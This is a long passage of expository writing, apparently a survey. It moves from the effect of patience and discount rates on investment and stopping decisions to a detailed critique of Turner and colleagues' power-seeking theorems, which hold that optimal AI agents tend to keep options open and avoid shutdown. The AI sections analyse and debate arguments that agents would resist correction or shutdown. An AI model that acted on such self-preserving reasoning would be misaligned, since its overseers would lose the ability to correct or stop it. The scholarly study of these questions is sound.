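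Changing the investment cost from yearly payments to a lump sum reverses the effect of patience because it changes the final payoff. In the theorem's terms, waiting is the process and investing stops it. Compared with starting today, a firm that would have to pay c every year gains c − π for each year it waits, and its final payoff is zero. The theorem therefore applies, and the patient firm waits longer. With a lump-sum cost I, the firm loses π for each year it waits, and its final payoff is −I. This violates the theorem's condition, and the impatient firm waits longer to delay paying I.

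If a firm will sell the finished project for V, its final payoff is V − I, or zero if it declines the project. The patient firm again waits longer. The theorem requires this payoff to have an upper limit, which V does not have in McDonald and Siegel's model, but the trigger formula also shows that the patient firm waits longer.

The theorem applies beyond investment. A more patient job seeker searches for longer, even if the cost of searching changes and the seeker learns about the market along the way. More patient shareholders pay a firm's debts for longer before letting it default. When an agent can try several uncertain activities before settling on a safe one, and learns nothing about the others from trying one, a more patient agent tries each for longer.

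### When the agent can also steer

In many problems the agent also influences what happens before it stops. A more patient agent still values such a problem at least as highly, as long as the final payoff is non-negative. If the future depends only on the current state, the more patient agent also continues in every state where a less patient one would. It may still stop sooner, because it may steer towards the stopping point faster.

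In Quah and Strulovici's counterexample, an agent starts at 0 and moves along a line at speed 1 or speed 2. Between 0 and 1, it earns 1 per unit of time at the slow speed and loses 0.01 at the fast speed. Between 1 and 10, it earns a large amount M at either speed. Beyond 10, it loses M. Every agent should travel slowly from 1 to 10 and stop there, so the only remaining choice is how fast to travel from 0 to 1.

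When M = 10, an agent with a discount rate of 0.1 per unit of time hurries through the first stretch to reach the high earnings sooner, and stops at time 9.5. An agent with a rate of 5 puts much more weight on the small earnings available immediately, so it travels slowly for about a third of the first stretch before speeding up, and stops at about time 9.7. Both agents stop at the same place, but the more patient one stops first.

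The relationship reverses again at very low rates. An agent with a rate of 0.01 goes slowly all the way and stops at time 10. It gains little by reaching the high earnings sooner, because it will collect all of them anyway, while going slowly adds 1 to its total. Quah and Strulovici state in a footnote that hurrying is best at every sufficiently low rate, but this cannot be true for a fixed M. The counterexample still works, because it needs only a pair of rates at which the more patient agent stops first.

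Quah and Strulovici show that the expected result holds under stronger conditions. They assume that one number describes the state and moves continuously with random shocks, that a higher state always brings a higher payoff, and that the final payoff is zero. A more patient agent then pushes the state higher and stops later. The counterexample violates the condition that higher states bring higher payoffs, because earnings collapse beyond 10. A positive final payoff can also undo the result, even if that condition holds. A patient agent may work towards a prize and stop when it wins, while an impatient agent decides the prize isn't worth the effort and carries on.

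### Discount rates that change over time

The stopping theorem assumes that the agent knows in advance how heavily it will discount each future date. If the discount rate depends on events, an agent can be more patient in every possible outcome and still stop first. Quah and Strulovici give the example of a project that costs 1 now and 2 in the next period, and then brings either a gain of 21 or a loss of 4 with equal probability. An agent that halves its weight on payoffs each period values the project at 0.125 and starts it. A second agent uses the same weights, except that it gives the loss a weight of ½ instead of ¼. It values the project at −0.375 and refuses, because its extra patience applies only to the bad outcome.

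Interest rates also change while a firm waits to invest. Alvarez and Koskela (2002), in *Irreversible Investment Under Interest Rate Variability*, studied a project that costs 1 and whose value grows by 1 per cent a year, when the interest rate drifts towards a long-run level of 3 per cent. They begin with a case without uncertainty. If today's rate is 5 per cent and the firm expects it to stay there, it should invest when the project is worth 1.25. If the firm knows that the rate will gradually fall, it should wait until the project is worth more, which means 1.40 at one of the speeds of adjustment they consider.

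A firm that treats a temporarily low rate as permanent makes the opposite mistake and waits too long. At a constant 1.5 per cent, it should wait until the project is worth 3. If the rate will rise towards 3 per cent at the same speed of adjustment, it should invest at 1.75. The decision therefore depends on the rate the firm will face while it waits as well as today's rate. Alvarez and Koskela also find that uncertainty about the interest rate raises the trigger, and that uncertainty about the project's value strengthens this effect.

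The discount rate can also depend on the project's risk, since investors demand a higher return from a volatile project that moves with the stock market. Wong finds that, when volatility is low, the higher discount rate lowers the trigger by more than volatility itself raises it, so the trigger first falls and then rises as volatility increases. Researchers who compare safe and risky projects could therefore mistake the effect of different discount rates for a direct effect of uncertainty.

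### When a higher interest rate increases investment

*Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment* (Chetty, 2004) shows that lower interest rates, which monetary policy relies on to encourage investment, can fail to do so when firms learn by waiting. In the model, a firm invests now only if the project's expected profit is positive and would grow by less than the interest rate if the firm waited for more information. A lower rate makes more projects profitable, but it also reduces how much firms lose by waiting.

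Chetty illustrates the model with a project that costs 100 and brings in 140 a year later if it succeeds, or 80 if it fails. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a firm which waits a year learns for certain whether the project would succeed, whereas Chetty's firms receive only an imperfect signal. A firm that starts out 95 per cent confident of success faces these values:

| Interest rate | Invest now | Wait a year, then decide |
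|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| 10% | 24.5 | 23.6 |
| 30% | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The firm invests now at a rate of 10 per cent but waits at 2 or 30 per cent. At 2 per cent, delay costs so little that it is worth waiting to avoid a 5 per cent chance of failure. At 30 per cent, the project's expected profit is so small that a modest chance of loss matters a great deal. This firm invests immediately only if the rate is between 3.5 and 28.5 per cent.

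A firm that is 92 per cent confident invests immediately only when the interest rate is between 8.6 and 18.6 per cent, and one that is less than about 91 per cent confident never does. If the economy contains firms with every level of confidence, raising the rate from zero leads the most confident firms to invest immediately, followed by less confident ones. Beyond about 13 per cent, firms begin to stop investing immediately, the least confident first. Current investment therefore rises with the interest rate and then falls, which is the backward-bending curve of the title. Chetty's *Interest Rates, Irreversibility, and Backward-Bending Investment* (2007), the published version, reaches the same conclusion.

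A low rate encourages waiting in this model but removed the reason to wait in the factory example because the bad outcomes differ. Chetty assumes that a failed project loses money at every interest rate, so news of failure would always change the firm's decision. Here, revenue of 80 can never repay a cost of 100. The factory earns income forever even at the low price, so a low enough discount rate makes it worth building whatever the news.

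The simple model also implies that no firm with any doubt about its project would invest at a zero interest rate, which is unrealistic. Chetty points out that firms replace worn-out machines without needing to learn anything first, and that delay has costs other than interest, such as profits lost to rivals. With these additions, investment is positive at a zero rate, and the curve still bends backward as long as the other costs of delay are not too large. The result also holds when firms choose how much to invest. With competition, it holds if early investors can earn large enough profits before others copy them.

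In this model, a lower interest rate always makes firms more valuable, even when it reduces current investment. Firms spend longer gathering information and then choose better projects. A government that cuts rates to increase construction this year could therefore get less of it, even though the cut benefits every firm it was meant to encourage.

Chetty cites studies in industries from mining to property development which find that firms change when they invest in response to interest rates. This supports one part of the mechanism and could help explain why many economists have failed to find a clear negative effect of interest rates on total investment. But Chetty acknowledges that the evidence doesn't show how important the timing effect is for the economy as a whole. Comparing industries would be a sharper test. If the model is right, a rise in interest rates should be more likely to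 increase investment where firms can learn a lot by waiting, such as among high-technology start-ups, and more likely to do so in the short run than in the long run.

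## How averaging over many reward functions favours open options

Turner and colleagues ask which first moves are best under many different objectives. Their analysis therefore doesn't require anyone to wait for news about the world, as a firm does in the investment models.

The argument starts from a Markov decision process without rewards. Suppose, for example, that an agent stands at the entrance of a building with a corridor on each side. The west corridor leads to room A, and the east corridor leads to rooms B and C. The agent has to keep moving until it reaches a room, where it stays forever, so the rooms are terminal states.

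### Options as patterns of visits

A visit distribution records how often a policy takes the agent to each state. A visit t steps from now counts as γ^t, so later visits count for less. The agent in the building has three possible plans, and at γ = 0.9 they give these visit distributions:

| Plan | Entrance | West corridor | East corridor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, then A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
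| East, then B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| East, then C | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, because the agent is in exactly one state at each time step. If the environment involves chance, the entries are expected visits.

To value a plan, we multiply each entry by the reward in that state and add the results. If room A pays 1 per step and every other state pays nothing, the western plan is worth 8.1 and the eastern plans are worth nothing. The optimal value of a state s is the largest such sum:

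V*(s) = max over f in F(s) of Σ f(x)R(x),

where F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from s. The environment alone determines F(s), and the reward function determines which member of it is best. This lets Turner and colleagues compare the options at two states before choosing any rewards.

Some plans add nothing to an agent's options. If an agent can stay in either of two neighbouring states, it can also alternate between them forever, but staying in the better one is always at least as good. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution dominated if no reward function makes it the single best choice, and they can leave such distributions out of their theorems.

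### POWER and optimality probability

POWER measures how well an agent can do from a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The discounted visits after the first step add up to γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per visit. Otherwise, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

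If rewards are independent and uniform on [0,1], POWER is 1/2 in the west corridor, which leads to one room, and 2/3 in the east corridor, which leads to two. Going east is therefore more POWER-seeking than going west by Turner and colleagues' definition, because it leads to higher expected POWER.

POWER also depends on how the agent can move between its options. In one part of the main example, an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but it must return on the next step, so it can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of its position approaches 7/12, halfway between the values for one room and for two.

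An action's optimality probability is the probability that it is optimal for a reward function drawn from the distribution. In the building, a very patient agent chooses its first move to reach the best room, because the corridors hardly matter. With independent uniform rewards, each room is equally likely to be best, so going west has an optimality probability of 1/3 and going east has 2/3. If two actions tie for best, both count as optimal, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1.

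Both measures depend on the distribution. If we were sure that only room A gave a reward, going west would be optimal with probability 1, and the west corridor would have more POWER than the east corridor. To say that agents "tend" to go east, Turner and colleagues need a claim that does not depend on one choice of distribution.

### The permutation argument

The eastern side of the building contains a copy of the western side. If we ignore room C, each side has a corridor that leads to one room. We can therefore pair each reward function with the one we get by swapping the rewards of the two corridors and swapping the rewards of rooms A and B.

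Suppose that going west is strictly better under some reward function R. Write W and E for the corridors, and k = γ²/(1 − γ) for the discounted number of visits to the final room. Then

γR(W) + kR(A) > γR(E) + k × max[R(B), R(C)].

After the swap, going west is worth γR(E) + kR(B), which is at most what going east was worth before. Going east is now worth γR(W) + k × max[R(A), R(C)], which is at least what going west was worth before. Going east is therefore strictly better after the swap. Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so no two west-favouring functions share a partner. There are therefore at least as many east-favouring functions as west-favouring ones.

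The argument works for any γ between 0 and 1. Room C can only help the eastern side, and it has no counterpart in the west. To see its effect, suppose that the rooms pay 9, 5 and 1 in some order and the other states pay nothing. The six arrangements form three pairs:

| Rewards of A, B, C | Better direction | After swapping A and B | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 5, 1 | West | 5, 9, 1 | East |
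| 9, 1, 5 | West | 1, 9, 5 | East |
| 5, 1, 9 | East | 1, 5, 9 | East |

East is better in four arrangements and west in two. Each pair that includes an arrangement favouring west also includes one favouring east, so these pairs balance. The difference comes from the arrangements in which C is the best room.

Turner and colleagues prove the general version for any two actions, as long as the visit distributions after one include a copy of those after the other. The copy must be made by swapping pairs of states and leaving the rest in place. Their result about optimal actions also requires that the agent can reach the states that can follow either action only by taking one of those two actions at the start. Otherwise, a swap could change the value of a third action.

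### What "most" means

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all functions we can make by shuffling its rewards among the states. The table shows only part of an orbit, because a full shuffle can also move rewards to the entrance and the corridors. If the building's six states all have different rewards, the orbit contains 720 functions. A very patient agent goes west under 240 of them and east under the other 480.

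Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many functions strictly satisfy it as strictly reverse it. Ties count for neither side. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most". Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 and the other five give 0. Going west is better if the rewarded state is A or the west corridor, and the directions tie if it is the entrance. Going east is better if the rewarded state is B, C or the east corridor, which is a majority of only three to two.

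Distributions over reward functions also have orbits. Shuffling a distribution changes which states tend to receive high rewards. But if the rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, shuffling changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member. An inequality that holds for most members of every orbit must then hold for that one. Under independent uniform rewards, the east must therefore have at least as high an optimality probability as the west, whatever the value of γ.

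The theorems do not require uncertainty about the reward. Each agent in the table knows its own rewards. The building involves no chance, although the theorems allow for it. If the rewards are 9 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C, the agent goes west, and the theorem describes the rest of the orbit.

Some later descriptions blur this point, such as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which presents the distribution as the agent's own beliefs about its reward. An agent that was unsure of its reward, and could learn nothing more before choosing a room, would compare the rooms' average rewards. With independent uniform rewards, these averages would be equal, so the agent would gain nothing by going east.

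### When POWER and optimality probability disagree

Optimal agents do not necessarily seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. Turner and colleagues show this with an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the action that leads to the lower POWER is optimal with probability 2/3.

A very patient traveller at a crossroads can go to an inn or a railway station. The traveller can stay at the inn forever or continue to the station. From the station, the traveller must go on to one of two towns and stay there. The inn therefore gives access to three permanent homes and the station to two. If each home's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best available home has an average reward of 3/4 from the inn and 2/3 from the station.

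If a town is the best home, which happens two thirds of the time, the traveller should go straight to the station, because going by way of the inn would delay arrival by one step. If the inn is the best home, the traveller should go there. Going to the inn is thus optimal with probability 1/3, although it leads to more POWER.

The two measures give different results because one averages amounts of reward and the other counts rankings. Travellers who prefer a town lose an average of 3/8 by visiting the inn, but only once. The 1/3 of travellers who prefer the inn gain an average of 1/4 per step forever by going there. A one-off loss has no effect on a long-run average, so the difference in POWER is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, which equals 3/4 − 2/3.

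The permutation argument for optimal actions does not apply to the crossroads. Every route to a town through the inn takes an extra step, so relabelling the states cannot turn the direct routes into the indirect ones. POWER and optimality agree more closely at a fork where the directions lead to separate sets of permanent states. Turner and colleagues show that if one set contains a copy of the other, both measures tend to favour the larger set for agents that maximise long-run average reward.

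### From a count to a prediction

Even where the permutation argument applies, it counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but designers do not choose arrangements at random. If they succeed in making room A the most rewarding 95 per cent of the time, a very patient agent will go west 95 per cent of the time, although two thirds of the possible arrangements favour the east.

Turner and colleagues raise this problem. They note that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find the members that avoid harmful power-seeking. Turner goes further in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He concludes that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" because most goals conflict with human ones. This conclusion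 needs a premise about how likely each goal is, which the theorems do not supply.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. We want to know what agents will do given the choices designers make, but the theorems describe what would happen if designers used no judgement. Thorstad develops the objection in the 2026 paper with an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent that maximises long-run average reward would choose shutdown under this reward function. Only about 19 per cent of the function's permutations strictly favour shutdown, but the agent acts only on its own values.

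To make a prediction from the count, we would have to believe the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other permutations. Thorstad gives the example of a person who would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. One permutation of that person's values favours robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more harmful permutations, but it hardly makes the person more likely to have become a criminal.

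A defender can reply that any claim about what agents are "likely" to want needs some distribution. Gallow, who studies randomly chosen desires, asked any readers of a draft who objected to his assumptions which distribution he should use instead. A symmetric distribution is reasonable for an observer who knows nothing about where an agent's goals came from. It is harder to justify for a system whose designers selected its training data and tested its behaviour. The choice of distribution then depends on empirical facts about training, which the permutations cannot settle.

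Later theorems address parts of this problem. A chapter of Turner's dissertation, based on joint work with Tadepalli, replaces optimal agents with "retargetable" decision procedures, which we can direct towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. Turner argues that useful training processes are often retargetable. In the building, suppose a clumsy agent reaches its best room 80 per cent of the time and each of the other rooms 10 per cent of the time. It is rarely optimal in any strict sense, but swapping the rewards of A and B still redirects it. As before, it is more likely to go west in two of the six arrangements and east in the other four.

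The same work also gives lower bounds on how strong the tendency is, which the original theorems do not. As the power at stake grows, a greater share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking. If the eastern side had 99 rooms instead of two, 99 per cent of the arrangements of distinct room rewards would favour it. Designers would then have to avoid a larger share of the possible settings, which weakens the objection but does not answer it, because a careful designer might still avoid them reliably.

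Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They assume that an agent has learned one goal from the set of goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They show that, under some simplifying assumptions, such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation.

This is a more direct reply because training now rules out many goals, but the remaining goals still need weights. Suppose training has taught a very patient agent to value room A at 5 and room B at 3, but the agent has never encountered room C. It will go east if it values C at more than 5. If all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely, it goes east half the time. If the value can't exceed 6, and all values from 0 to 6 are equally likely, it goes east only one time in six. How often it goes east therefore depends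 on how the agent extends what it has learned to unfamiliar cases.

Thorstad thinks capable systems trained on broad data will extend human values well enough to avoid disaster. As partial evidence, he reports that the language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours when he asked it to imagine curing cancer as quickly as possible. This shows the model can recognise a bad plan, but Turner points out that an AI might know what its designers wanted without acting on it. A conversation about an imaginary plan is weak evidence of what a system would do if it could carry it out.

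### How many states count as one outcome?

The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad illustrates this by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless mental activity, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in the rest of the environment, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

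Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. If agents would choose Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by offering it to them. If agents would treat Dreamland as just another form of shutdown, we can infer little about their behaviour from the number of states in it, so it is unclear why the number of states should matter in the original problem.

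The difficulty appears if we divide room A into three smaller rooms that the agent can choose between, so that the west has three rooms and the east has two. If all five rewards are independent and identically distributed, a very patient agent goes west with probability 3/5. If the three western rooms always have equal rewards because nobody cares about the difference between them, they act as a single room and the probability stays at 1/3. The full set of permutations includes many reward functions that treat the three rooms very differently, and an observer may have no reason to take those functions seriously.

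The theorem is still true, but Dreamland shows that applying it requires a reason to treat the states on each side as separate outcomes whose rewards could plausibly be swapped. An agent's goals might distinguish many states of the outside world but only a few forms of shutdown. That would support the original conclusion, but it is a claim about the agent's goals and does not follow from the symmetry.

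### From more options to more power

Even an agent that keeps its options open may not seek power in the ordinary sense. Thorstad argues that the theorems support a conclusion about avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe requires agents to seek enough control to disempower humanity permanently. An agent can seek POWER to save whales or help people, though Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

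In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. An observer expects every possible outcome to satisfy the agent equally well on average, and learns nothing about the agent's desire for one outcome from its desire for another. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. It is also equally likely to prefer either of any two of the three plans, but the chance of going east is 2/3 because two of those plans begin by going east.

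With three or more acts, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between outcomes C and D. If the observer's uncertainty about each desire follows the same normal distribution, the agent chooses the coin toss about 30 per cent of the time and each certain outcome about 35 per cent of the time. The toss's value is the average of the desires for C and D, so it is less likely to be extreme, and an act usually needs a high value to beat two rivals.

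Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, because more plans begin with them. In an online discussion of a draft, he added that such acts may be less predictable, which creates a bias against them, and that he did not know which effect would be stronger in a particular decision. He finds no general bias towards survival or gaining resources. He therefore objects to the step from having more choices to having more power. His result still depends on independent desires, which an agent that cares about broad features of the world would not have.

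Two other papers challenge wider arguments about instrumental convergence, the idea that many final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence* (2024) questions the step of treating something as promoting a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its current goals. Neither objection affects the permutation argument, because it involves counting optimal actions under reward functions that stay fixed.

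Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim in a more general setting. The agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome, so the model needs no discount factor. A position's power depends on which lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) the agent can bring about from it. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first.

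The result is weaker if the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Suppose one position gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Another position lets the agent choose between the probabilities 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and the probabilities 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses the first position, and an agent with the opposite preference chooses the second. The two preferences are equally likely, so agents choose each position equally often. The extra option doesn't change this, because the only agents that prefer it would have chosen the second position without it.

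Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and gives each of the others a probability of 1/3. A second position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent happy with only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3.

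Shuffling the outcomes does not change either agent's preference, so all the agents in an orbit prefer the same position, but the two orbits have opposite preferences. We therefore cannot predict from symmetry alone which position agents will tend to choose. We also need to know whether they are more likely to be easy or hard to please.

The problem shrinks when one of the positions offers nearly complete control. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty can do well under almost any goal, so the appeal of that position doesn't depend much on whether the agent is easy to please. Tarsney therefore expects the results to be most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining such control, and much less informative about agents that face strong rivals and would have to give up a lot to gain it. An agent can even have complete control without reducing anyone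 else's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever the others suggested, each of them has complete control over the toppings.

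## How the discount factor changes the power-seeking results

The discount factor enters the power-seeking theorems through the visit distributions, in which a visit t steps from now counts as γ^t. When γ is close to 0, nearly all the weight after the starting state falls on the agent's next state. When γ is close to 1, nearly all of it falls on the states where the agent ends up. The theorems therefore compare different features of the environment at different discount factors:

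| Discount factor | What the agent compares | What the theorem needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | Next states | A deterministic world and independent, identically distributed rewards | No tendency towards any action |
| Every γ between 0 and 1 | Whole paths, including their timing | A copy of every visit distribution | The action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal |
| γ = 1 | Long-run averages | A copy of every long-run pattern of visits | Agents tend to end up in the larger set |

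The formula for POWER is undefined when the discount factor is 0 or 1, so Turner and colleagues define POWER at each of those values as the limit it approaches there.

### Agents that look one step ahead

At γ = 0, only the reward in the next state matters. If the agent's moves have deterministic outcomes and rewards are independent and identically distributed, each possible next state is equally likely to have the highest reward. A door to a hall with a thousand exits is therefore no more likely to be the best choice than a door to a cupboard. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a post from July 2020, concludes that there is no instrumental convergence at γ = 0.

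The result depends on each move leading to a single state with certainty. If one of three moves is instead a coin toss between two states, that move is less likely than either of the others to be best, because of the bias against chance that Gallow found. This effect does not depend on later options.

POWER still varies between states at γ = 0. If moves are deterministic, a state's POWER is the expected value of the highest reward among its next states. With uniform rewards, that is 1/2 for one next state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. The hall therefore has more POWER than the cupboard, but an agent that looks only one step ahead gains nothing from the hall's exits, because it would use them on the second step. An observer who relied on POWER alone would wrongly expect these agents to prefer the hall.

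### Results that hold at every discount factor

The permutation argument works for every γ between 0 and 1 because relabelling states leaves the timing of visits unchanged. Turner and colleagues show that if rewards are independent and identically distributed, and one action offers a copy of another's options plus at least one more, the action with more options is strictly more likely to be optimal and leads to strictly more POWER. But the two actions may tie at γ = 0 and γ = 1. At γ = 1, for example, the extra option might be a detour to a room the agent can already reach, which doesn't change the long-run average reward.

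*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* illustrates the method with Frank, who picks a red, blue or green gem and then faces different choices depending on the gem. The earlier theorems implied only that he was equally likely to pick each gem at γ = 0 and equally likely to end in each terminal state at γ = 1. Between those values, a direct calculation would have to measure the set of reward functions that satisfy a complicated system of inequalities. The post avoids this calculation by using the fact that the blue gem offers everything the red gem does and more. If one action's options contain two separate copies of another's, the first action is at least twice as likely to be optimal.

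The requirement for exact copies is strict. Suppose an agent can enter a room and stay there, or walk to a junction and then choose between two other rooms. The first room is one step away and the others are two steps away, so no relabelling turns one path into another. We can still calculate the answer if we know the distribution. Rescaled to an average per step, the first plan is worth x, the reward in the first room. The second is worth

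(1 − γ)j + γ × max(b, c),

where j is the junction's reward and b and c are the rewards in the two rooms. If x is uniform on [0,1], it falls below any number m in that range with probability m. The probability that the junction is better therefore equals the expected value of the second plan, (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or (3 + γ)/6. It rises steadily from 1/2 to 2/3 as the agent becomes more patient. Turner and colleagues report the same probabilities in one of their examples.

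Greater patience does not always strengthen a tendency. Suppose the agent can either enter a room and stay, or pass through one state into a single other room. With uniform rewards, the two plans are equally likely to be optimal at every γ. Now let each reward be the larger of two uniform draws, which makes high rewards more common. Each reward is then more likely to be above its mean than below it. The second plan's value is a weighted average of two rewards, which pulls it towards the mean, so the first plan is optimal with probability 1/2 + (γ − γ²)/9. This probability peaks at 52.8 per cent when γ = 1/2 and falls to 50 per cent at γ = 0 and γ = 1, where the second plan's value depends on only one reward.

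In a similar example by Turner and colleagues, the probability is (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, which also equals 1/2 at γ = 0 and γ = 1. They use it to prove that we cannot always tell from a map of the environment alone which action is more likely to be optimal, even if rewards are independent and identically distributed.

### Where very patient agents end up

When γ = 1, only the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state matters. This share is the policy's recurrent state distribution (RSD). An agent that settles in state x has the RSD e_x, which puts a weight of 1 on x and 0 on every other state. An agent that alternates between two states forever has a weight of 1/2 on each. RSD(s) is the set of all such distributions available from s, and we can obtain it from the visit distributions:

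RSD(s) = {lim (1 − γ)f(γ) as γ → 1, for f in F(s)}.

Multiplying discounted visits by 1 − γ converts them into shares of time. As γ approaches 1, the share spent on any finite journey goes to zero, so a room ten steps away counts the same as a room next door. Copies are therefore easier to find at γ = 1. Two rooms at the ends of corridors of different lengths have different visit distributions, but swapping the rooms turns one RSD into the other.

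Theorem 6.13 in the published version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* compares two sets of RSDs, D and D′, that are available from the same state. Let P(D) be the probability that a member of D achieves the highest average reward. The theorem states that

if D contains a copy of D′, then P(D) ≥ P(D′) for most reward distributions,

where "most" has the orbit meaning from the permutation argument. As in the permutation argument, a swap must not affect any third possibility, so the states visited under D and D′ must not appear in any competing RSD outside the two sets. If D contains an extra RSD that is the unique best for some reward function, the reverse inequality does not hold for most distributions.

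Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state x in which the agent can remain forever, such as shutdown. If the agent could instead remain in some other state y, then

P(RSD(s) without e_x) ≥ P(e_x) for most reward distributions.

The proof swaps x and y. This turns e_x into e_y, which belongs to the first set, so the first set contains a copy of the second. The two sets together include every RSD, so there are no others to consider. If the agent can also remain in a third state, the reverse inequality does not hold for most distributions.

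Turner and colleagues use a small grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, with 11 states in which the agent can remain, one of which represents shutdown. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, each of the 11 is equally likely to have the highest reward. Very patient agents therefore avoid any particular one, including shutdown, under 10/11 of reward functions.

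These results are about where an agent ends up. An agent that wanders for a long time before entering the best room has the same long-run average reward as one that goes there directly. To predict the first move, we need a stricter standard called Blackwell optimality. A Blackwell-optimal policy remains optimal at every γ close enough to 1, so it does not waste steps. Even then, we can use the theorem to predict the first move only if we also know which moves lead to which destinations.

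### How close to 1 is close enough?

Real agents need not have a discount factor of exactly 1. Turner and colleagues extend the results to values near 1 by proving that POWER is Lipschitz continuous in γ, meaning that a change in γ changes POWER by at most a fixed multiple of that change. So if one state has strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also has more at every γ sufficiently close to 1. The same is true of optimality probability for continuous reward distributions.

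Continuity does not tell us how close γ must be, and delays make the requirement stricter. If an agent must walk through ℓ states before it has any choice, and rewards have mean 1/2, its POWER at the start is

(1 − γ^ℓ)/2 + γ^ℓ × POWER at the end of the walk.

A state next to two terminal rooms has a POWER of 2/3. A state ℓ steps away from a choice of three such rooms has more POWER only if γ^ℓ is greater than 2/3. In an example by Turner and colleagues, the distance is one step, so the threshold is γ = 2/3. By the same formula, the threshold is 0.960 for ten steps and 0.996 for a hundred.

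The same arithmetic bears on one of their strongest statements about shutdown. If an agent will be shut down unless it takes preventive action, they write, prevention is optimal under 10/11 of reward functions "no matter how complex the preventative action". This is a statement about the limit. Suppose prevention takes 100 steps and then gives the agent a choice of ten permanent states, while accepting shutdown takes effect at once. With independent uniform rewards, prevention is better with probability 1/2 + (9/22)γ^100. If the 100 steps bring no reward at all, the probability is (10/11)γ^100. The results are:

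| Discount factor | Ordinary rewards during prevention | No reward during prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | Almost 0% |
| 0.99 | 65% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 87% | 82% |
| Limit as γ → 1 | 91% | 91% |

Both columns reach 10/11, but at γ = 0.99 one is above one half and the other is below it. The effect of a given γ also depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses about 97 per cent of its weight in a year if a step is a day. If a step is a year, a reward a century away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight.

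Continuity also depends on the agent finding the best policy. Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER for agents that know only some of the plans, since otherwise anyone able to buy a winning lottery ticket would count as having the power to win the lottery. This version can change abruptly with γ if the agent's method of choosing plans does, so a result at γ = 1 may not hold for such an agent at γ = 0.999.

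### When patience lowers POWER

Since POWER is an average per step, a more patient agent does not automatically have more of it. Take the state from the paper's main example in which the agent can stay or visit a neighbour and return. Let the state's own reward be x and its neighbour's be y. If x is higher, the agent stays and earns x per step. If y is higher, the agent alternates, starting with y, and its rescaled average is (y + γx)/(1 + γ). Each case has a probability of 1/2. With uniform rewards, the higher of the two averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3, so

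POWER = ½ × 2/3 + ½ × (2/3 + γ/3)/(1 + γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

This falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1. An impatient agent cares only about the next reward and can always get the better one, but a patient agent also cares about the step after that, when it may have to return to the worse state.

Turner's dissertation gives a more extreme case, in which an agent chooses which of two states to visit first and then must alternate between them forever. Its POWER is 2/3 at γ = 0 but only 1/2 at γ = 1, the same as that of an agent with no choices.

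The ranking of two states can also reverse. Call one state the market. It leads to three stalls, and every stall leads to the same terminal state. The agent gets the best of three rewards once and then a reward it cannot influence, so the market's POWER is

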